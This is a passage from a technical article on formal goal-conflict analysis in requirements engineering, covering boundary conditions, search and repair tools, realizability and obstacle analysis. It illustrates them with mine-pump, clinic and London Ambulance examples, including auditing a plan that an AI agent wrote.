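In the paper's worked tableau for the mine, the pump reacts in the same state as the sensors, which simplifies the graph. Three kinds of state survive: no methane and no high water, no methane and the pump on, and no high water and the pump off. The candidate describes everything else:

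◇((¬high ∧ methane ∧ pump) ∨ (high ∧ (methane ∨ ¬pump))).

Degiovanni and colleagues point out that this is more general than ◇(high ∧ methane), which implies it. The extra generality is of little use, though, because it comes from states in which only one goal fails, such as high water with the pump off. The three surviving kinds of state are exactly those that obey both rules, so the candidate is equivalent to "at some point the controller breaks a rule". This is ¬G, which the non-triviality condition is supposed to exclude. The tool's test for non-triviality only compares how the formulas are written, so it does not detect ¬G in another form. Later papers require that BC not be logically equivalent to ¬G.

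On other specifications, the method found clashes that the patterns had missed. Given the achieve-avoid pattern itself, it returned four boundary conditions in 0.43 seconds. One covers the case where R holds first and P holds only in the next state, which matters if R is a single event. For example, a patient may tell the clinic on Monday never to contact the family, then miss an appointment on Tuesday. The pattern's condition ◇(P ∧ R) does not cover this case, because the refusal and the missed appointment never occur in the same state. The method also found two boundary conditions for the TCP goals in 1.31 seconds.

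Of the nine specifications, the London Ambulance Service, a well-known case study with five goals, took the longest to analyze. The program found one boundary condition in 11.68 seconds, nearly all of which went to building the tableau. The condition is a formula with 42 literals (propositions or their negations) joined by 58 logical operators. A dispatcher could not check whether it describes a real problem, and few engineers would try to. Degiovanni and colleagues name readability as one of the main things to improve.

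### Why the tableau method is correct but incomplete

The method is correct in that everything it returns is a boundary condition. Steps 1 to 4 can produce bad candidates, but step 5 tests each one. The guarantee is only as strong as that test, as the disguised ¬G in the mine example shows.

A complete method would also return a boundary condition whenever one exists. The tableau method does not, and the 2016 paper gives a small counterexample with two goals:

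- □○p: p holds in every state after the first.
- ◇¬p: at some point p does not hold.

Both can hold only if p is false in the first state. If p is true there, it is true for ever and the second goal fails. The formula "p", which describes only the first state, is therefore a boundary condition. But the method produces only formulas with at least one temporal operator, so "p" is never a candidate. It tries three others:

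| Candidate | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| □p | It contradicts ◇¬p even without the other goal, so it is not minimal. |
| ◇p | Both goals can still hold, because p may be true only later. |
| ◇(¬p ∧ ○¬p) | It contradicts □○p even without the other goal, so it is not minimal. |

The program discards all three and reports no conflict. An auditor should therefore treat a boundary condition from this method as a finding, but an empty result does not prove that the goals never conflict.

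### Searching for boundary conditions

Building the tableau becomes too slow for larger specifications. Checking whether a given formula is a boundary condition takes only a few solver calls, so another approach is to generate many formulas and keep those that pass.

Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, start with every subformula of the goals and domain properties, together with its negation. The program then combines pairs of formulas and makes random changes, such as swapping one operator for another. After each round it keeps the formulas with the highest scores. A formula's score is the sum of four parts:

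- 1 point if it contradicts the goals taken together
- 1/n for each of the n goals whose removal leaves a satisfiable set
- 0.5 if it differs from ¬G
- 1 divided by the formula's length, to favour short formulas

For the mine, the scores of three formulas work out as follows:

| Formula | Contradicts the goals | Satisfiable without one goal | Differs from ¬G | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
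| high | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| high ∧ methane | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| ◇(high ∧ methane) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

"High" and "methane" are both in the starting set, so combining them once produces "high ∧ methane". This is already a boundary condition, although it describes only the first state. Two random changes, one that adds ¬ in front and one that turns ¬ into ◇, produce the more general formula. The less general formula scores slightly better because it is shorter.

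The team ran the program ten times on each of 16 specifications and found at least one boundary condition for every specification. The tableau tool reached its three-hour limit on the six largest. But the search was unreliable on hard cases. It succeeded in all ten runs on the mine and took two seconds on average to find a first condition. It succeeded in only three runs on the London Ambulance Service, and those took 26 minutes on average. The slowest run, on a protocol for sharing access to a resource, took more than nine hours to reach its best formula.

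The two methods also find different boundary conditions. The tableau tool produced 18 for the ten specifications it could handle, and ten of these neither implied nor followed from any condition the genetic algorithm found. For the first retraction pattern, the genetic algorithm found up to 39 conditions in a run, none logically related to the one the pattern supplies. Degiovanni and colleagues sensibly recommend applying the patterns first where they fit, then searching for more conditions.

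Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, noticed that boundary conditions often look alike. For example, □(high ∧ methane) and ◇(high ∧ methane) differ by one symbol. In 14 of the same 16 specifications, more than 70% of the conditions found by earlier tools were within three small edits of another condition.

Their program, LOGION, uses this regularity. It starts from ¬G, which usually fails only the non-triviality condition. At each step it makes up to 50 variants of the current formula by renaming, inserting or deleting a symbol, then moves to the variant with the highest score. It saves every boundary condition it finds and does not return to the last four formulas it visited.

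In one-hour runs, LOGION found an average of 27,112 boundary conditions for the mine, compared with 75 for the genetic algorithm. For the London Ambulance Service, LOGION took an average of 1.2 seconds to find its first condition, compared with 913 seconds for the genetic algorithm. LOGION failed only on AMBA, a 21-goal specification for communication inside computer chips, where testing a single formula takes 24 calls to the solver.

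Someone still has to filter and rank the 27,000 formulas for the mine pump, which has only two goals. Many must be near-copies of one another, and many are probably close to trivial because the search starts from ¬G and changes one symbol at a time.

The published times also deserve some caution. When Zhong and colleagues reran the tableau tool, it handled neither the mine nor the London Ambulance Service within three hours. The 2016 paper reports about 12 seconds for the London Ambulance Service, and the 2018 paper reports five. The difference has no published explanation.

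### Constructing boundary conditions from the goals' syntax

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, showed that a program often doesn't need to search at all. Their first method, SyntacBC, edits ¬G directly:

1. Write ¬G as "goal 1 fails, or goal 2 fails, or …".
2. Replace one of these parts with a narrower special case of it.
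3. Check that the special case can occur while the domain properties and all the other goals hold. If it can, the edited formula is a boundary condition.

For the mine, "the no-flooding goal fails" is ◇(high ∧ ○¬pump). A special case is that it fails in the first state, which is high ∧ ○¬pump. The result is

(high ∧ ○¬pump) ∨ ◇(methane ∧ ○pump).

This meets all three conditions. It contradicts the two goals together, but each half contradicts only one of them, so dropping either goal leaves a possible trace. It also differs from ¬G because it excludes traces in which the only failure is a flooding failure after the first state.

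The method was more than 1,000 times as fast as the best earlier tool, a version of the genetic algorithm that filters its results during the search. The table compares times in seconds for six specifications. Size is the total number of variables and operators in all the formulas. The tableau times come from the 2018 paper, the times for the two search methods from Zhong and colleagues, and the SyntacBC times from Xia and colleagues. The teams used different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

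| Specification | Goals | Size | Tableau, full run | Genetic, first condition | Local search, first condition | SyntacBC, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 2 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Railway crossing | 2 | 22 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.008 |
| Telephone | 2 | 31 | 5 | 61 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| London Ambulance Service | 5 | 32 | 5 | 913 | 1.2 | 0.020 |
| Lift controller | 8 | 124 | none in 3 hours | none in 1 hour | 389 | 3.6 (reports that none exist) |
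| AMBA | 21 | 415 | none in 3 hours | none in 1 hour | none in 1 hour | not tested |

A plan like the clinic's has a handful of goals, so it is closer in size to the mine than to AMBA. Computing time is no longer the main problem for an audit this size.

LOGION found boundary conditions for the lift controller, but SyntacBC reports that there are none. Xia and colleagues prove that no boundary condition can exist if one goal already follows from the others and the domain properties. The lift controller and a load balancer in the same collection both contain such a goal. The researchers blame a solver bug for the boundary conditions that the filtering tool reported for these two specifications.

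Their theorem implies that a redundant goal can hide a divergence. Suppose an engineer writes the mine's no-flooding goal twice. Dropping either copy leaves the other, so the contradiction remains, minimality fails, and the mine no longer has a boundary condition, even though the danger is unchanged. This matters in practice because even the carefully reviewed rules in Feng and colleagues' study included redundant ones. An auditor should remove redundant goals before looking for divergence, or check the goals in pairs.

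### When a boundary condition describes no real clash

The definition also counts some compatible goals as divergent. Xia and colleagues prove that for two goals, neither of which follows from the other, "exactly one of the goals holds" is a boundary condition. For example, two of the clinic's goals are that patients' files stay encrypted and that the clinic eventually sends a letter. "Exactly one of these holds" contradicts the two goals together but is consistent with either goal alone. It also differs from ¬G because it excludes the case where both fail. The goals therefore diverge under the definition, even though the clinic can always encrypt its files and send the letter.

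A report of "divergence found" is of very little use by itself, because almost any two independent goals would produce it. The useful result is the formula these methods return, and only if it describes circumstances that really make the goals conflict.

Xia and colleagues conclude that a helpful boundary condition should not be a list of alternatives joined by "or", in which each alternative defeats a different goal. They propose accepting only formulas that describe a single course of events, state by state. Their second method, SemanticBC, builds such formulas for a pair of goals:

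1. Find a trace that violates only the first goal. In the mine, the water is high and then the pump is off.
2. Find a trace that violates only the second. Methane is present and then the pump is on.
3. Merge the two traces state by state, and drop the one point on which they disagree, here whether the pump is on.

The remaining condition is "high ∧ methane" in the first state. This is less general than ◇(high ∧ methane), because it applies only to that state, but anyone who works in the mine could understand it. The method took 0.05 seconds on the mine example and just under five minutes on the lift controller.

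Another way to recognise a real clash is to check whether a controller can prevent the circumstances that cause it. Degiovanni and colleagues suggested using boundary conditions this way in 2018. They gave the mine's specification to RATSY, a program that tries to construct a controller that satisfies a set of goals whatever the environment does. RATSY reported that no such controller exists, so the goals are not realizable. The team then checked whether a controller could prevent particular boundary conditions. It could prevent one of the more complicated ones, but not ◇(high ∧ methane), because it cannot control the water and gas enough to keep high water and methane from occurring together. Of the two, only ◇(high ∧ methane) therefore explains why the goals cannot be guaranteed.

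The same test casts doubt on one of the 2018 paper's results. A standard repair for the mine weakens the no-flooding goal so that the pump must run only when the water is high and there is no methane. On the repaired specification, the tableau tool found no boundary conditions, while the genetic algorithm found 43. Degiovanni and colleagues say that these would need further attention and repairs. But a simple controller that runs the pump exactly when the previous state had high water and no methane now satisfies both goals, whatever the sensor readings. Every boundary condition contradicts the goals, so none of the 43 can occur under this controller. The weakened goal still permits a flood for as long as methane is present, a danger that none of the formulas can express.

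In the clinic, an agent can avoid "exactly one of the goals holds" by encrypting the files and sending the letter. It cannot avoid ◇(Missed ∧ □¬Consent), because whether patients miss appointments and whether they consent depends on the patients. If plan A requires a call after every missed appointment, the agent cannot guarantee both the plan and the patients' goal, and an auditor can establish this without opening any patient records.

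## Which detected conflicts matter

Under the standard definition, plan A diverges from the patients' goal, and encrypting patients' files diverges from sending letters. Both pairs get the same verdict, so an auditor still has to find out which one is a problem. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to sort boundary conditions, but they disagree about which conditions to keep.

### Why almost any two goals diverge

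The trouble comes from the condition "exactly one of the goals holds", which for two goals G and V is (G ∧ ¬V) ∨ (¬G ∧ V). Suppose G is "the clinic eventually sends a letter" and V is "the files stay encrypted". Every trace then belongs to one row of this table:

| G | V | Does the condition cover the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | no |
| holds | fails | yes |
| fails | holds | yes |
| fails | fails | no |

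The first row gives logical inconsistency, the two middle rows give minimality, and the last row gives non-triviality.

The condition therefore qualifies whenever each goal can hold without the other and both can fail together. If they cannot fail together, a slightly narrower condition usually qualifies. So in a plan with ten independent goals, a tool could report a divergence for all 45 pairs.

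A useful boundary condition helps an engineer see what to change. Xia and colleagues compare the output of several tools for a lift with two goals: the door opens after every call, and it opens only when the lift is at the floor. A genetic search returned □(call ∧ ¬atfloor), meaning someone is always calling and the lift is never at the floor. An engineer will notice from this that a goal is missing, that the lift must come when called. Their own tool, SyntacBC, returned "someone calls and the door never opens, or the door at some point opens away from the floor", which only lists how each goal can fail.

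### Preferring more general conditions

Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) proposed the first filter along with their genetic search. One boundary condition is more general than another if the other implies it. For the mine pump, ◇(high ∧ methane) is more general than "high ∧ methane", which describes only the first state. Dealing with the general condition also deals with the specific one, so the filter drops the specific one.

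Keeping only the most general boundary conditions removes many redundant ones, but the most general conditions also tend to be the least informative. For example, no boundary condition can be more general than "some goal fails or some domain property is false". Xia and colleagues prove that this is itself a boundary condition if no goal is redundant and the goals do not already entail the domain properties, which is often the case.

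For the clinic, the formula would be "the agent fails to phone after a missed appointment, or the clinic discloses something without consent, or telling a relative about an appointment discloses nothing". The last part cannot happen, because it denies a domain property. But it is the only part that distinguishes the formula from "at least one goal fails", so the formula meets the non-triviality condition only because of an impossible case. A tool that had this formula on its list and always kept the most general formula would discard every useful finding.

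### Removing conditions that describe the same clash

Generality also fails to recognise some duplicates. Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, give an example from the mine, a condition that the tableau tool had produced:

◇(high ∧ ¬methane ∧ pump ∧ ○((¬high ∧ ¬pump) ∨ (high ∧ (methane ∨ ¬pump)))).

One detected conflict describes a point where the water is high, there is no methane and the pump is on, followed by one of five kinds of state. In four of them the pump has turned off, which breaks the no-flooding goal regardless of the other goal. In the fifth, the pump is still on, the water is still high and methane has appeared, which is the clash that ◇(high ∧ methane) describes. Neither formula implies the other, so the generality filter keeps both.

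Luo and colleagues instead compare conditions by subtraction. A formula f is a "witness" of a boundary condition φ if φ ∧ ¬f is not a boundary condition, meaning that φ no longer describes a conflict once the circumstances in f are removed. Two boundary conditions are contrastive if neither is a witness of the other. Here ◇(high ∧ methane) is a witness of the long formula, because what remains of the long formula after the subtraction breaks only the no-flooding goal. The long formula is not a witness of ◇(high ∧ methane), because high water and methane can also coincide in the first state. The filter therefore keeps ◇(high ∧ methane) and drops the long formula. When two conditions are witnesses of each other, it keeps the shorter one.

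The genetic search found boundary conditions for 10 of 16 specifications. The table gives the average number per run for four of them.

| Specification | Found | After the generality filter | After the contrastive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 40.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Cash machine | 64.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| TCP | 53.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lift | 28 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

None of the ten needed more conditions than the lift. A second version of the program filters during the search. Whenever it finds a boundary condition, it adds its negation to the domain properties, as if those circumstances never occurred, and searches again. It stops when it can show that none remain. For the cash machine, this cut the average time from 259 seconds to 25.

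One or two formulas are few enough for engineers to read, but the filter can keep the wrong ones. Xia and colleagues prove that "exactly one of the goals holds" is a witness of every other boundary condition for the same two goals. Removing the traces where exactly one goal holds from any such condition leaves only traces where both fail, because a boundary condition never covers traces where both hold. Dropping one goal then doesn't restore consistency, because the other still fails, so what remains violates minimality.

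◇(high ∧ methane) is not a witness for "exactly one holds" in return, because the pump can be off when it should be on, or on when it should be off, without high water and methane ever coinciding. So if "exactly one holds" is on the list, the contrastive filter discards ◇(high ∧ methane), the only condition that a mine worker could use.

Something like this probably happened in the 2021 experiments. The second version of the program stops only when one goal follows from the other goals and the enlarged domain properties. Ruling out ◇(high ∧ methane) would not meet this test in the mine example, because a faulty controller could still break either goal alone. But all ten runs on the mine stopped this way, each with a single condition, so that condition cannot have been ◇(high ∧ methane). The filter removes duplicates well, but it cannot distinguish a condition that explains the clash from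 one that only restates the failures.

Luo and colleagues also say they don't try to cover every divergence, because each repair changes the goals and therefore the list of divergences. This is sensible for an engineer who will repair the goals and rerun the tool, but a short list is less reassuring to an auditor who must approve or reject a plan as it stands.

### Estimating likelihood by counting traces

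Another way to shorten the list is to deal with the most likely conflicts first. Nobody has statistics for a new system, so *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues, 2018) estimates likelihood by counting traces. Their program takes all traces of length k that fit the domain properties and computes the share that first reach the boundary condition in the last state.

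For the mine and k = 2, an auditor can do the count by hand:

1. Three propositions (high, methane and pump) give 2³ = 8 possible states, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 traces. All of them fit the one assumption in the model, that a running pump soon lowers the water.
2. High water and methane must not coincide in the first state, which leaves 6 of the 8 states.
3. They must coincide in the second state, which leaves 2, one with the pump on and one with it off.
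4. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 traces, and 12/64 ≈ 0.19.

As the traces get longer, the share falls to 12% for k = 3, 2% for k = 10 and almost zero for k = 50. The share for the long formula from the tableau tool stays at about 6.2%. Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that the engineer should deal with the long formula first.

This seems to be bad advice. Luo and colleagues point out that the long formula gets its score from the four kinds of state in which only the no-flooding goal fails. When they kept only the fifth kind, ◇(high ∧ methane) was the more likely of the two. They found the same problem elsewhere. In seven of the ten specifications, conditions that passed the contrastive filter had ranked below redundant ones.

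The share can fall to zero even when a conflict is almost certain to happen soon. High water and methane already coincide in the first state of 16 of the 64 traces. With the 12 above, that makes 28 traces, or 44%, in which the clash has happened by the second state. Few traces reach it for the first time at step 50 because nearly all of them have reached it earlier.

The steady 6.2% cannot be a share of first occurrences. Each trace has at most one first occurrence, so the shares for different steps should add up to no more than about 100%, but 6.2% at each of 1,000 steps adds up to about 6,200%. The program probably counted traces that had already satisfied the long formula, in which case the two percentages measure different things.

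Even a correct count would give every trace the same probability. That would mean methane is present in the mine half the time, and a patient's consent in the clinic changes at random from one moment to the next, whereas most people decide once and rarely reconsider.

### Rare conflicts with grave consequences

Better statistics would fix the estimates, but likelihood would still be a poor basis for ranking conflicts that differ in severity. Suppose the clinic promises to follow up within a day and not to call at weekends. These goals conflict whenever a patient misses a Friday appointment, which might happen every week, and the patient then waits until Monday. Suppose also that one patient in 5,000 is hiding their treatment from a violent relative who is listed in their file. Under plan A, the agent calls that relative.

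An agent that makes 20,000 such calls a year would expose about four patients to danger. An auditor who ranked conflicts by likelihood and had time for only one would miss this danger and work on the weekend calendar clash, which is far more likely. Automation makes the danger worse, because even a rare case can happen repeatedly at the clinic when a program takes the same action thousands of times.

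Degiovanni and colleagues calculate a "severity", but the word is misleading because it measures how reliably a boundary condition defeats a goal, not who gets hurt. The program takes the traces that satisfy a particular goal and counts how many of them reach the boundary condition. If hardly any do, the condition is severe for that goal. For ◇(high ∧ methane), the result is practically zero for both goals, so the method rates the condition as equally severe for flooding and for explosion.

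Someone who knows the patients has to supply that information. Likelihood is then a reasonable way to order conflicts of similar gravity.

### Conflicts that the agent cannot avoid

An auditor can also check whether the agent could avoid the clash, which doesn't require probabilities. SemanticBC, Xia and colleagues' method for building readable conditions, partly does this by ignoring disagreements over anything the environment controls. In their cash machine example, the only clash they describe was over whether the customer's password was correct. The machine doesn't control that, so they discarded the clash and the method reported none.

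Realizability makes the question precise by treating it as a game in which the environment and the controller take turns. In the mine, the environment chooses whether the water is high and whether there is methane, and the controller then sets the pump. The controller wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies all the goals. The goals are realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Goals can be satisfiable without being realizable, because satisfiability requires only one trace that satisfies them all, and that trace may depend on the environment making particular choices.

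When goals are unrealizable, an engineer wants to know which ones are responsible. An unrealizable core is a subset of the goals that is unrealizable by itself. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives the example of an arbiter, a program that grants requests from two clients:

- φ₁ = □(r₁ → ◇g₁): the first client's requests eventually succeed.
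- φ₂ = □(r₂ → ◇g₂): the second client's requests eventually succeed.
- φ₃ = □(¬a → ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂): the arbiter grants nothing while a signal a is off.

The environment can make a request and then keep the signal off forever. The smallest cores are {φ₁, φ₃} and {φ₂, φ₃}, and an engineer has to resolve both. The clinic's problem has the same form, with a missed appointment as the request, the phone call as the grant and the patient's consent as the signal. Plan A's subgoal and the patients' goal form a core that excludes the encryption goal, so the auditor can also use the core to see whose goals conflict.

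*Unavoidable Boundary Conditions* (Cirelli, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2025) argues that the standard definition of a boundary condition is too weak, and uses realizability to strengthen it. In the paper's experiments, the new definition gave a "non-trivial" reduction in the conditions that existing tools produce. The paper also relates unavoidable conditions to unrealizable cores and to counter-strategies, which are winning strategies for the environment, and shows that the conditions help engineers repair unrealizable goals. This is the most promising of the remedies because it tests whether the environment can force the conflict on the system, rather than comparing the formula with other formulas.

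As a simplified test, an auditor can check by hand whether the environment can bring about the condition regardless of what the agent does. This test clears the letter and the encryption, but not plan A and the patients' goal.

The simplified test works better on pairs of goals than on individual formulas. In the mine, the environment can also force the condition "exactly one goal holds" by making high water and methane coincide in the first state and preventing either from recurring. Whatever the controller does with the pump in the second state breaks exactly one goal, and nothing triggers either goal again. So when two goals really clash, an uninformative condition may be unavoidable too.

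Among unavoidable conditions, the auditor should prefer those that describe only what the environment does, such as high water and methane, or missed appointments and consent. The 2025 paper *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* builds its simplest explanations this way. Each is a finite list of the environment's choices that shows why no controller can succeed.

The result of any such test depends on the assumptions about the environment. The 2019 paper on synthesized systems notes that an engineer can make goals realizable either by weakening them or by assuming more about the environment. In the clinic example, adding the assumption □(Missed → ◇Consent), or "every patient who misses an appointment eventually consents", makes both goals realizable, because the agent can wait for consent before it calls. The report then shows no conflict, even though the conflict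 remains in the clinic, where some patients never consent. An auditor should therefore check the assumptions before trusting a result of "realizable", especially if the system that wrote the plan also wrote the assumptions.

### Automatic repair with ACoRe

Once a conflict seems worth resolving, a program can propose how. ACoRe, the 2023 method for resolving conflicts, takes the domain properties, the goals and a list of boundary conditions. It leaves the domain properties alone and searches for small changes to the goals, such as replacing one operator with another or moving part of one goal into a different goal. It scores each candidate on four points:

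- whether the new goals are consistent with the domain properties
- what share of the boundary conditions they resolve
- how few edits separate the new text from the old
- how many traces the old and new goals have in common

ACoRe's developers tested it on 25 specifications with four search methods. The two genetic methods found at least one resolution for every specification, and ACoRe generally offered between one and eight. Engineers had already published repairs for eight specifications, and ACoRe reproduced three of those repairs. It is therefore a good source of options but often misses the one an engineer chose.

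For the mine, ACoRe can produce both repairs that engineers had worked out by hand. One weakens the no-flooding goal in the familiar way, which accepts some risk of flooding. The other requires the pump to stop only when there is methane and the water is not high, which accepts some risk of an explosion. Each adds one condition to one goal. The engineer's choice between them matters a great deal to anyone who works in the mine, but none of the four scores reflects the difference.

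The clinic's conflict has a similar pair of repairs:

| Goal that changes | New formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's subgoal | □((Missed ∧ Consent) → ◇Tell) | The agent must call the relative only if the patient consents. |
| The patients' goal | □((¬Consent ∧ ¬Missed) → ¬Disclose) | The clinic needs no consent to disclose while a missed appointment is open. |

Both remove the boundary condition, and both add one proposition. But the second withdraws the protection from exactly the patients who need it here.

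A shorter edit is even worse. Changing the first symbol of the patients' goal from □ to ◇ gives ◇(¬Consent → ¬Disclose), which the clinic satisfies if, at just one moment, it has consent or discloses nothing. This also counts as a resolution, because ACoRe requires only that some trace satisfy both the boundary condition and the new goals. The count of shared traces would penalise the edit, but one of the genetic methods gives that count a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for resolving boundary conditions. Counting traces also has the same weakness here as it had as a measure of likelihood, because the few traces that a repair newly permits may be the ones the value was meant to prevent.

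ACoRe is designed for an engineer to inspect the options and choose one. It also assumes that the original goals are close to what the engineer intended, so a small change is probably a correction. That is reasonable when one team wrote all the goals and may have overstated some of them. In an audit, however, an AI system wrote the plan, and the patients' goal expresses what somebody else cares about. Even a small change to that goal is a concession on the patients' behalf, which neither the program nor the clinic's engineer is entitled to make.

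The auditor can prevent this by locking the goals that express values, as ACoRe already does with domain properties, and letting the program edit only the plan. If no change to the plan resolves the conflict, someone who can speak for the patients has to decide whether their goal should give way. Repairs to the plan must also be checked. The first repair in the table respects confidentiality, but it requires nothing for patients who have not consented, so the clinic still needs plan B to reach them.

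## Obstacle analysis: what can make a single goal fail

Plan B respects confidentiality, but the letter may go to an address that the patient left last year. The clinic would then fail to reach the patient, even though this goal conflicts with no other. In requirements engineering, an obstacle is a condition that could prevent a goal from being met. Colin Potts introduced the idea in 1995, and van Lamsweerde and Letier defined it formally in KAOS.

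Obstacle analysis starts from the observation that people tend to write goals as if everyone will do their part. A journal might first set the goal that reviewers return their reviews within four weeks, without considering that a reviewer may have the wrong deadline in mind or never have received the request. If nobody thinks of such cases while the goals can still be changed, programmers have to deal with them later, when fewer remedies are left.

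### The definition

Let G be a goal and Dom the domain properties. A statement O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

- Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O is true and the domain properties hold, G fails.
- Domain consistency: {O, Dom} ⊭ false. O does not contradict the domain properties, so it can actually happen.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use an example to show why the definition requires an obstacle to be consistent with the domain. A device's alarm must sound whenever the device is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might worry that the alarm stays silent during start-up, and that the device could be starting up and running with low pressure at the same time. This would defeat the goal, but the device cannot be in both modes at once, so this is not an obstacle.

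An obstacle is a boundary condition for a single goal, and the two definitions match almost exactly. If the obstacle O, the domain properties Dom and the goal G cannot all be true, then O and Dom entail ¬G, so the logical inconsistency condition becomes the obstruction condition. Minimality requires that removing any one goal leave the remaining statements consistent. With only one goal, those statements are O and Dom, so minimality becomes domain consistency.

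Non-triviality is the only condition with no counterpart for obstacles, so ¬G itself counts as an obstacle if it can happen. This makes sense for a single goal, because "the clinic never reaches the patient" is a useful starting point for finding causes.

### The runway example

Pilots use reverse thrust to slow a plane after landing. The goal is that reverse thrust is available whenever the plane is moving on the runway, and the software relies on the wheels to tell whether it is. The refinement has two subgoals:

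- □(Moving → WheelsTurning), an expectation about the plane and the runway
- □(WheelsTurning → ReverseThrust), a requirement on the software

The example goes back to a real incident. To find out how the expectation can fail, an engineer can use regression, as for the mine pump:

1. Negate it. This gives ◇(Moving ∧ ¬WheelsTurning), so at some point the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning.
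2. List what the wheels need in order to turn. They must be out, they must not be blocked, and they must not be aquaplaning, which means sliding on a film of water.
3. Replace ¬WheelsTurning with the failure of each of these conditions in turn.

The result is three obstacles: ◇(Moving ∧ ¬WheelsOut), ◇(Moving ∧ WheelsBlocked) and ◇(Moving ∧ Aquaplaning).

The engineer now wants to know whether there are others. A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is "domain-complete" for a goal G if {¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G, so that the goal holds whenever none of the obstacles occurs. The three facts about wheels don't establish this, because they describe what turning wheels need and leave open whether anything else can stop them. The proof requires a fourth domain property:

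□((Moving ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning) → WheelsTurning).

The three obstacles form a complete set only if the model includes this property. If it doesn't, Van Lamsweerde and Letier have the engineer write down the remaining case, in which the wheels are out, free and not aquaplaning but still do not turn. The engineer can then look for a cause or, if experts say the case is impossible, add the fourth property.

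The experts may be wrong. If a plane can also touch down so lightly that its wheels barely grip the runway, the fourth property is false, but the set of obstacles still passes the completeness test. The proof therefore shows only that the set is complete if the engineer's beliefs about wheels are true. In the clinic, an auditor who assumes that a letter sent to the right address always reaches the patient can prove a set of obstacles complete even though it omits a housemate opening the letter.

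### Deriving obstacles for other goals

The same steps work for any achieve goal □(C → ◇T). Its negation is ◇(C ∧ □¬T). If T requires some condition N, then ◇(C ∧ □¬N) is a candidate obstacle. The model doesn't need to contain these conditions at the start, because the engineer can ask people who know the domain what T requires.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this to a program that schedules meetings. One goal is that people attend a meeting if they know about it and the date suits them. For them to attend, the meeting must take place, the date must still suit them on the day, and they must have the right date in mind. Each requirement yields an obstacle. The method reproduced all 17 obstacles that Potts had found informally for this program and added about a dozen more.

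They also worked out patterns that engineers can use instead of doing the derivation themselves, and verified each pattern with a proof tool. The table shows four of the dozen or so patterns for achieve goals. In the clinic examples, C is "the patient misses an appointment" and T is "the clinic reaches the patient".

| Pattern | What the engineer knows | Obstacle | A clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
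| One-step regression | T requires N. | ◇(C ∧ □¬N) | The patient needs a phone or an address, and has neither. |
| Milestone | M has to happen before T. | ◇(C ∧ □¬M) | The letter has to arrive first, and never does. |
| Non-persistence | N has to last from C until T. | ◇(C ∧ (¬T U (¬N ∧ ¬T))) | The address on file has to stay correct, and the patient moves too soon. |
| Starvation | T requires N. | ◇(C ∧ □(¬T U ¬N)) | A nurse has to be free to call, and other work always comes first. |

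A fuller version of the milestone pattern gives two obstacles that cover every way the goal can fail and cannot both occur. Either the letter never arrives, or it arrives and the patient still never learns of the appointment.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier offer rules of thumb for people who would rather avoid formulas. If an agent needs information to do its job, the engineer should ask whether that information could be missing, late or wrong. It may be wrong because it is out of date or corrupted, or because the agent drew a false conclusion or confused one record with another. These rules are less accurate than the formal method and come with no guarantees, but they are probably the most useful part of the method for auditing AI-generated plans. They can be applied to prose, and an agent built on a language model can make all of these mistakes.

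The advice on where to begin is to take the leaf goals. A high-level goal produces vague obstacles that need a lot of refinement, and people find it easier to refine what they want than what they want to avoid. Plan A has three leaf goals, and each has obstacles that an auditor can name in a minute:

- The agent finds the relative's number. The number in the file may now belong to a stranger.
- The agent phones the relative. Somebody else in the household may answer.
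- The relative passes the message on. The relative may forget, or may no longer be in touch with the patient.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier want the search for obstacles to be exhaustive for safety and security goals, but accept a less thorough one for lower-priority goals.

### The London Ambulance study

The London Ambulance Service's new dispatch system failed twice, in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed a goal model from the official inquiry report, derived obstacles for its leaf goals and compared them with what had happened. They list more than 30 obstacles for the part of the model about sending an ambulance and confirming that it is on its way. Seven of these match events from 1992. For example, radio blackspots blocked messages, and crews pressed their status buttons in the wrong order or not at all.

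The obstacles cover all the problems that occurred, but the goal model and the account of the failures came from the same report, so the analysts knew what had gone wrong before they started. The study therefore shows that obstacles can describe such failures, but not that engineers would have found the obstacles in 1991. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also note that some obstacles made each other worse during the two failures, which a list of separate obstacles does not show.

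The study is more convincing on what to do once an obstacle is known. The dispatch software printed an order at the ambulance station, and crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one it had chosen. Poor handling of this one obstacle caused many of the reported failures. Van Lamsweerde and Letier work out several remedies:

| Strategy | What it changes | Remedy for a crew that takes another ambulance's order |
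|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | the refinement | The order names no vehicle, and the crews decide which one goes. |
| Obstacle prevention | adds a goal that forbids the obstacle | An automatic system stops an ambulance from leaving unless its own terminal shows an order. |
| Domain transformation | the facts around the software | The printed order leaves out the location, which appears only on the chosen ambulance's terminal. |
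| Obstacle reduction | how often the obstacle occurs | Rewards or penalties discourage crews from swapping. |
| Mitigation | the consequences | The crew reports the swap, so the software knows which ambulance is on its way. |

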